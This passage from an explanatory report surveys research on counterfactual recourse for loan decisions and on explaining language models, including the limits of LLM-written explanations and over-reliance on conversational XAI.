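Finally, the applicant has to be able to act on the advice. Someone on a fixed salary may be unable to earn 2,000 euros more but have enough savings to pay off 3,300 euros of debt. The more distant counterfactual is better for this person. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the actions that reverse an unfavourable decision. According to a study summarised in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people were more likely to accept an automated decision if the advice seemed reasonable. How able they felt to follow the advice was linked to acceptance only when they did not feel very able to follow it.

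### Generating realistic counterfactuals

The plausibility of a counterfactual is difficult to measure. One earlier method, MOC, checks its distance from the nearest real case, but a single unusual case can make an implausible counterfactual near it seem plausible. *CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an adversarial random forest to estimate how common each combination of features is.

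A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases into small groups called leaves. To train the adversarial version on loan data, the program first invents applicants by drawing income and debt separately, which produces many unlikely combinations. It then trains a forest to tell the invented applicants from the real ones. Next, it draws new applicants from within the leaves of that forest, where the combinations are more realistic, and trains another forest on them. It repeats this until the forest can no longer tell the difference. By then the features are roughly independent within each leaf, so the estimated density of a case $x$ is

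$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{l:\,x\in X_l}\pi_l\prod_{j}\hat p_{l,j}(x_j)$$

The sum covers the leaves $X_l$ that contain $x$. The weight $\pi_l$ is the share of real cases in leaf $l$, adjusted for the number of trees, and $\hat p_{l,j}$ is the density of feature $j$ within the leaf.

The forest can also generate cases. Dandl and colleagues add the model's predictions to the data as an extra column, so they can request cases with the prediction "approve". They fix most features at the applicant's own values and sample the rest from the forest, favouring changes to features that strongly influence the prediction. Because the forest only approximates the model, they run each result through the model itself and discard any still predicted as a refusal. Of the rest, they keep each counterfactual unless another is at least as good on closeness, sparsity and plausibility and better on at least one of them.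 A second version, MOCARF, uses the forest to supply candidates and plausibility scores to MOC's evolutionary search.

The researchers compared the two versions with MOC, with a variant called MOCCTREE that also accounts for how features depend on each other, and with NICE, which copies values one at a time from a similar case that got the desired result. They used artificial data with two to 20 features because the true density of real data isn't known. On average, both new versions produced more plausible counterfactuals than the other three methods, with little loss of closeness or sparsity. The forest on its own was also the fastest method. Its density estimate had a median correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for MOC's distance measure. On one simple dataset with two features, the forest's counterfactuals were less close and less sparse.

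A real example about coffee shows the limits of this kind of plausibility. A model had rated some Taiwanese beans from an altitude of 800 metres as bad. One counterfactual changed only the altitude, to 953 metres. Another changed the country to Colombia, the variety to Caturra and the altitude to 1,736 metres, a combination that fits the data because Caturra was the most common Colombian variety. But it also lowered the moisture of the beans from 10% to 1%, far below the 7 to 11% in the other published suggestions, and moved the harvest from 2014 to 2013, so no grower could follow it. Dandl and colleagues warn against reading counterfactuals as recommendations for action, since that would require knowing what causes what.

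### When the advice changes only the score

Suppose our applicant borrows 3,300 euros from a relative, pays off part of the bank debt and doesn't mention the new loan. The score reaches 10, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. The model has made a mistake, much as an image classifier does when an attacker changes a few pixels. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and the mathematics is similar. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, write both problems as

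$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d_1(x,x')+\lambda\, d_2(f(x'),y_t)$$

The program searches for an input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ and whose output $f(x')$ is close to the target $y_t$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two aims.

Leemann and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from non-adversarial recourse by comparing the model's prediction for a changed input, $f(x')$, with the input's true label, $y(x')$. The changed input is adversarial if the model gets it wrong, and it is non-adversarial recourse if $f(x') = y(x')$. They consider a bank where a model scores applications but human experts make the final decision, so advice that only improves the model's score will not get the applicant a loan.

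The researchers tested three recourse methods and three attack methods, using data about law students, two kinds of credit and criminal defendants. A simple classifier, trained on separate data, stood in for the experts. If it rejected a changed application, the researchers made the change 10% larger and tried again, up to five times. In the loan example, after five increases, the repayment would grow from 3,333 to about 5,368 euros and the score from 10 to 10.6.

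The attacks often satisfied the simulated experts more reliably than SCFE, a standard recourse method. Recourse methods look for the smallest change and tend to stop just past the model's decision boundary, while the attacks usually go further. Changing how the program measures distance made little difference, but the quality of the model mattered more. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 5%, but applicants needed more attempts to convince the experts. Training the model to resist attacks helped clearly on the law school data and less on the other datasets.

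Making the model more accurate is a sensible response to advice that exploits its errors, but it does not address the loan from a relative. In the formal definition, the true label depends only on the features in the application, so an applicant who hides a debt gets the same label as one who has paid it off. To distinguish them, we need to know which features affect a person's ability to repay and which are only correlated with it.

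*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with CountARFactuals, takes up this problem. It gives the example of a company that screens software engineers. A master's degree makes applicants better qualified. Frequent activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, is a sign of skill, but anyone can fake it with a tool that posts changes every day. If many rejected applicants do this, the company's next model will give GitHub activity no weight, and those who followed the advice to increase it will be rejected again.

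In simulations with college admissions data, König and colleagues retrained the model after applicants had acted on the advice they received. The acceptance rate among these applicants fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals, but didn't fall when it was restricted to actions likely to make the person qualified. The researchers had made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so the result shows that such a drop is possible, not that it is typical. They also found that advice to change a real cause of being qualified can fail. In one constructed case, all the rejected applicants get a degree, but only 18% of them are then qualified, compared with 55% of the earlier degree holders, so the updated model starts to reject people with degrees.

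In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed lending models that anticipate how applicants will respond. They tested the models on partly artificial loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. After applicants had acted, these models made smaller errors than ordinary ones, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger. However, the method needs a diagram of causes and effects, which a bank may not have, and the Taiwanese test used another model's scores as outcomes instead of actual repayments.

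Even applicants who honestly improve may be refused again, because their other circumstances can change before they reapply. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore treat recourse as repeated decisions about the same person and estimate its effects from records taken before and after the action. Our bank will also have to raise its threshold if it has money for only 100 loans and many refused applicants raise their scores to 10. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes taking this competition into account when choosing who receives advice and setting their targets. Personal targets can make success more likely, but they require more effort from applicants. A common target generally achieves more for the effort involved when the bank accepts that the advice will fail for many people.

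## Explanations and large language models

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some researchers at the conference tried to explain what LLMs do. Others used an LLM to put into words an explanation of a different model, such as one that assesses loan applicants. Here, an ordinary explanation method has already produced scores, and the LLM may misreport them.

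### How much of the conference was about language models

Of the four papers in the section on generative AI, one explains anomalies in data, not text. The other three cover the difficulties of explaining generated text, a bank's use of an LLM, and models that search a text for names and find none. The paper on banking and finance lawyers in dblp's list for Part III brings the number of papers on language models to four, about 4% of the 95 full papers. No title in the contents list for Part II of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* or in dblp's list for Part IV mentions a language model, but a count of titles will miss any paper in which one plays a minor part.

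Five of the 40 late-breaking papers and demos in the companion volume's contents list involve language models. They are XAgent, Inseq, the paper that uses ChatGPT to explain time series, and two late-breaking papers, one on switching off a language model's neurons and one on how to argue that an LLM can withstand attacks.

### From one label to a sequence of tokens

A loan model produces one number per applicant, so an attribution method needs to produce only one score per feature. A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability that it will answer the input $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

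$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is a separate prediction that needs its own explanation, and the input to each prediction includes every token the model has already written. For $n$ input tokens and $T$ output tokens, this gives $nT + T(T-1)/2$ scores. A ten-token question with a 100-token answer has 5,950 scores, of which 4,950 describe how parts of the answer influenced later parts.

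Adding up the scores for each input token makes the result shorter, but a token that made one part of the answer more likely and another less likely could get a total of zero. Indirect influence is also hard to see. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine". Among the scores for "Seine", the highest may be for "Paris", although the model wrote "Paris" only because the question mentioned France.

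The Inseq toolkit, which Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues demonstrated in Valletta, computes attributions of this kind. Researchers can lay out the scores as a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each output token.

### Seventeen problems with explaining the next word

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) look at a simpler case, in which a model predicts the next token of an unfinished sentence and the explanation is one score for each token in the sentence. Even here they find 17 problems, which they illustrate with short examples but do not test in experiments.

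| Stage | Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Some next words, such as "the", have no interesting explanation | Let users choose which words to explain |
| | Someone has to decide which input words are decisive | Ask linguists, or train a network to find them |
| | There are many ways to change a sentence | Have linguists design pairs of original and changed sentences |
| | It is unclear how similar a replacement word should be | Develop better ways to choose replacements |
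| | A change can affect the explanation directly as well as through the prediction | Draw a diagram of causes and effects |
| | There are several ways to measure the effect on an explanation | Compare measures for the changed words and the whole sentence |
| Explanation | The model picks words partly at random | Explain the probabilities of all likely words |
| | Tokens may be fragments of words | Average their scores or treat each word as one unit |
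| | Showing only the important words discards their scores | Replace less important words with less similar ones |
| | Someone has to decide how many words count as important | Let users keep the top-ranked words |
| Evaluation | The right scores are known only for the decisive words | Assess the other words separately |
| | There is no agreed standard for "accurate enough" | Justify the measure and make the procedure more systematic |
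| | Removing words leaves text unlike anything in the training data | Check for this, or retrain the model |
| | Explanations of sentences with different lengths are hard to compare | Compare the changed words and the rest separately |
| | It is unclear how much a prediction must change to count | Use changes with an obvious effect |
| | Changing the grammar often changes the meaning | Make minimal changes of one kind |
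| | No benchmark can cover every possible change | Start by classifying the main properties of the methods |

Randomness seems the least serious of these. A different random seed may produce a different word and therefore a different explanation, but a program can compute scores for any candidate word, whether or not the model picked it. Choosing which words to explain is harder. Suppose the model continues "After dinner they are not" with "hungry" 60% of the time and "tired" 40% of the time, and "dinner" scores 0.8 for "hungry" and 0.1 for "tired". It would be better to show both scores than to average them by probability, because the average, 0.52, describes neither case well.

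Word fragments cause a more practical problem. In one of the paper's examples, "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a", the tokeniser splits "grandpa" and "Himalayas" in two, turning eight words into ten tokens. If "Himal" scores 0.5 and "ayas" 0.1, averaging them gives the word 0.3 and loses half of their combined score. This is a serious flaw for Shapley values, which are supposed to add up. Amara and colleagues also suggest treating each word as a single player in the Shapley calculation, which preserves the total and reduces the number of possible combinations from 1,024 to 256. Their earlier method, SyntaxShap, already uses grammar to decide which words to group.

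The proposal to replace words according to their importance is less convincing. It would replace a word with score $w$ with one at a distance proportional to $1/w$, so an unimportant word would become almost random. Taken literally, the formula replaces even the most important words. To recover the scores, a reader would have to know the original sentence and guess how similar each word is to its replacement, whereas a row of numbers would show the scores directly.

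Many of the remaining problems concern evaluation. Amara and colleagues want to build sentences whose decisive words people know, then check whether an explanation gives those words high scores. In "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be", replacing "loving" with "strict" should change how the sentence continues, so an explanation should give "loving" a high score.

Even when it is settled which words are decisive, the result depends on the measure. Suppose "dinner" and "not" are decisive in "After dinner they are not", and a method gives the five words scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The ranking is perfect because the two decisive words have the highest scores. The cosine similarity with the ideal pattern (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) is about 0.94. But a measure that only counts a word as identified if it scores at least 0.35 would count "not" as missed.

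A deeper problem with using human expectations as the standard is that it can penalise faithful explanations. If a model ignores the word "not", a faithful explanation has to give "not" a low score and would fail this test. The paper also mentions that researchers could avoid this by changing each word in turn to see which change affects the model's prediction most. The decisive words would then depend on the model, so researchers would have to identify them again for each new one.

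The usual test of faithfulness keeps the words marked as important, removes the rest and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. For the dinner sentence, the model might have to continue the ungrammatical fragment "dinner not". If the prediction changes, the cause may be the odd input rather than the removal of words that mattered. Filling the gaps with a neutral padding token doesn't solve this, and it favours methods that highlight words very different from the padding. The choice of replacement pixel similarly affects the ranking of methods for images.

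### Switching off neurons

Researchers who study the inside of a network also have to choose a replacement value. To find out what a neuron does, they often switch it off (ablation) by replacing its output, then measure how the model's performance changes. A bad replacement value can disturb the rest of the network, so performance might drop sharply even if the neuron itself hardly matters.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared ways of replacing the values of neurons in attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in a text to another. They tested two models that generate text, OPT and Mistral, as well as RoBERTa, which analyses text, and ViT, which classifies images. They replaced the neurons' values with zero, with their average, or with values the network produced for other inputs, such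 as random characters, random tokens or generated text. They also tried "peak ablation", which uses the value at the highest peak of the neuron's distribution, roughly its most common value.

If a neuron outputs 0.2 for nine tokens out of ten and 4 for the tenth, its average output is 0.58, a value it never produces. Peak ablation would set it to 0.2, its usual output, and so remove only the occasional signal.

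Peak ablation worked best in most cases, but the best method depended on the model. In the models that generate text, setting neurons to zero was a close second, as one would expect, because most of their neurons have values centred on zero. Researchers who have used zero in those models probably don't need to repeat their work. The study improves a tool for investigating neurons but doesn't try to establish what any particular neuron represents.

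### Putting explanations into words

Castelnovo and eight co-authors worked on the second task in *Augmenting XAI with LLMs* (2024), using a bank as their example. The bank's system makes recommendations about corporate clients to relationship managers, the employees who deal with the clients in person. A manager who doesn't know the reason for a recommendation will find it hard to use in a conversation, so the researchers used a language model to explain the reasons in writing to people without technical training. A mistake in such an explanation could easily spread, because the manager may repeat it to a client who can't check it.

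Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) explain how to limit that risk. An existing method first computes an explanation of a model's prediction, and a separate language model only rewrites that explanation as readable text.

Errors can therefore arise both in the scores, which may not reflect what the first model computed, and in the text, which may not reflect the scores. For example, the refused loan applicant had scores of minus 25 for existing debts, minus 20 for a short employment record and plus 5 for income. A language model might write that the bank refused the loan "because of heavy debts and an unstable career". "Heavy debts" is a fair summary, but "an unstable career" is an invention, since an applicant with a short employment record may simply be young. The text also leaves out income, which counted in the applicant's favour.

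Errors of the second kind are fairly easy to look for. A program or a person can list the features the text mentions, whether each one raised or lowered the result, and their order of importance, then compare the list with the scores. This would catch a missing feature or a wrong sign, but it might not catch "unstable career", because the phrase corresponds to a real feature with a negative score.

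The XAgent demo explained AI systems through conversation. *From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022) had presented an earlier version, a chat agent based on a bank of questions that people ask about AI systems. That version relied heavily on fixed templates for its answers and ran in a Jupyter notebook, a programming environment that few bank customers would know how to use. For Valletta, *XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert) replaced the notebook with a web page and a chat window, and used a large language model to make the conversation more flexible.

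A template such as "Your debts lowered the score by 25 points" is dull, but it can't add a reason that the explanation method didn't supply. A language model can answer an unexpected follow-up question, but the answer may go beyond the computed scores without the user noticing.

### Can a language model explain itself?

In a 2024 workshop paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar argued against asking a language model why it gave an answer instead of using an attribution method. The model generates its "explanation" as it does any other text, by predicting tokens, and the result doesn't accurately describe the process that produced the first answer. Readers who believe it does may be harmed. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" to stress that they come from outside that process, but thinks they can still be valuable if they make people think critically about an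 answer.

The argument is a strong warning against taking such texts at face value, but an explanation isn't necessarily false because a model produced it by predicting tokens. The model could have learned to describe some of its own behaviour correctly, and experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

One way to test a language model's explanation is to use counterfactuals. If a model recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's debts as the reason, we can remove the debts from the application and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same however much we change the debts, the explanation was probably wrong or at least incomplete. If it changes, the debts do matter, but the model may also have relied on something it didn't mention, such as the applicant's name. Even an explanation that passes many such tests shows only which inputs affect the answer, not how the model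 calculates the answer from them.

Another response is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers and to base the explanation on that reasoning. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, a paper at the 2025 Istanbul conference, proposes this approach. Such explanations are more informative than a justification written afterwards if the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers can test this dependence too, by altering a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

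Sarkar's argument applies less directly to systems like those Zytek and colleagues describe, because their scores exist independently of the text. However, users rarely see those scores, and a well-written text can persuade them whether or not it is accurate. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI With Large Language Models* presents XAIstories, a system that turns Shapley values and counterfactuals into short narratives, and reports that over 90% of the general audience surveyed found the narratives based on Shapley values convincing. This finding is useful if the problem is that people ignore explanations, but it is not evidence that the narratives are faithful, and inaccurate narratives do more harm when they are convincing.

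In a 2025 experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* compared explanations given through a chat interface with explanations displayed on a dashboard. People who used the chat understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much, following its advice when they should not have. Using LLM agents to make the conversation more sophisticated increased this over-reliance.

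The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. This would explain why users understood the model better but were worse at judging when to rely on it. Someone who learns that debts matter to a loan model may feel able to judge the model while still not knowing when it fails. Developers of systems like XAgent therefore need to measure whether users reject bad advice, as well as whether they like the conversation.

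### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The Istanbul conference had a section called "Generative AI meets Explainable AI". It had five of the conference's 96 papers, according to the contents list of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, so it was about as small as its predecessor in Valletta. Four of the five involve language models, but only the paper on reasoning sets out to explain one. Two others use language models to write explanations, one for optimisation results and one for networks that process graphs. The fourth uses them to guide the training of other models. The fifth uses explanation methods to find faults in artificial data.

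Language models also play a larger role in conversational systems. *ECHO* gives a language model tools for answering questions about an AI system, so that it doesn't have to rely only on its own guesses. Its developers complain that explanation methods tend to serve programmers better than the people who have to use the results. The tools let the model compute a new explanation when a user asks an unexpected question, but it still has to choose the right tool and report the result correctly.

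A newer approach gives the language model access to the internal data of the model it is explaining. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2026) presents GSPELL, which explains neural networks that process graphs, such as collections of articles linked by citations. The network represents each article as a vector. GSPELL converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process and combines them with text from the graph. The language model then writes an explanation and picks out a small part of the graph that supports it.

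GSPELL's developers report a good balance between fidelity and sparsity, meaning that the explanations reflect the network's predictions while using little of the graph. They also report that the explanations did better on measures of how insightful people would find them. Fidelity is easier to establish for the selected part of the graph than for the text, because researchers can feed that part back into the network and see whether the prediction stays the same. They can't test the text this way, and it could give a wrong reason for a correct selection.

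*LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, focuses largely on how to evaluate explanations written by language models, and calls for methods that are more automated and better suited to their users. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explainability for language models themselves, emphasises institutions more. Herrera wants explanations to help people contest what an AI system does and hold the organisations behind it to account. An applicant who challenges a refusal, for example, needs the actual reasons for it, because a fluent explanation that gives the wrong ones could lead to an appeal on the wrong grounds.
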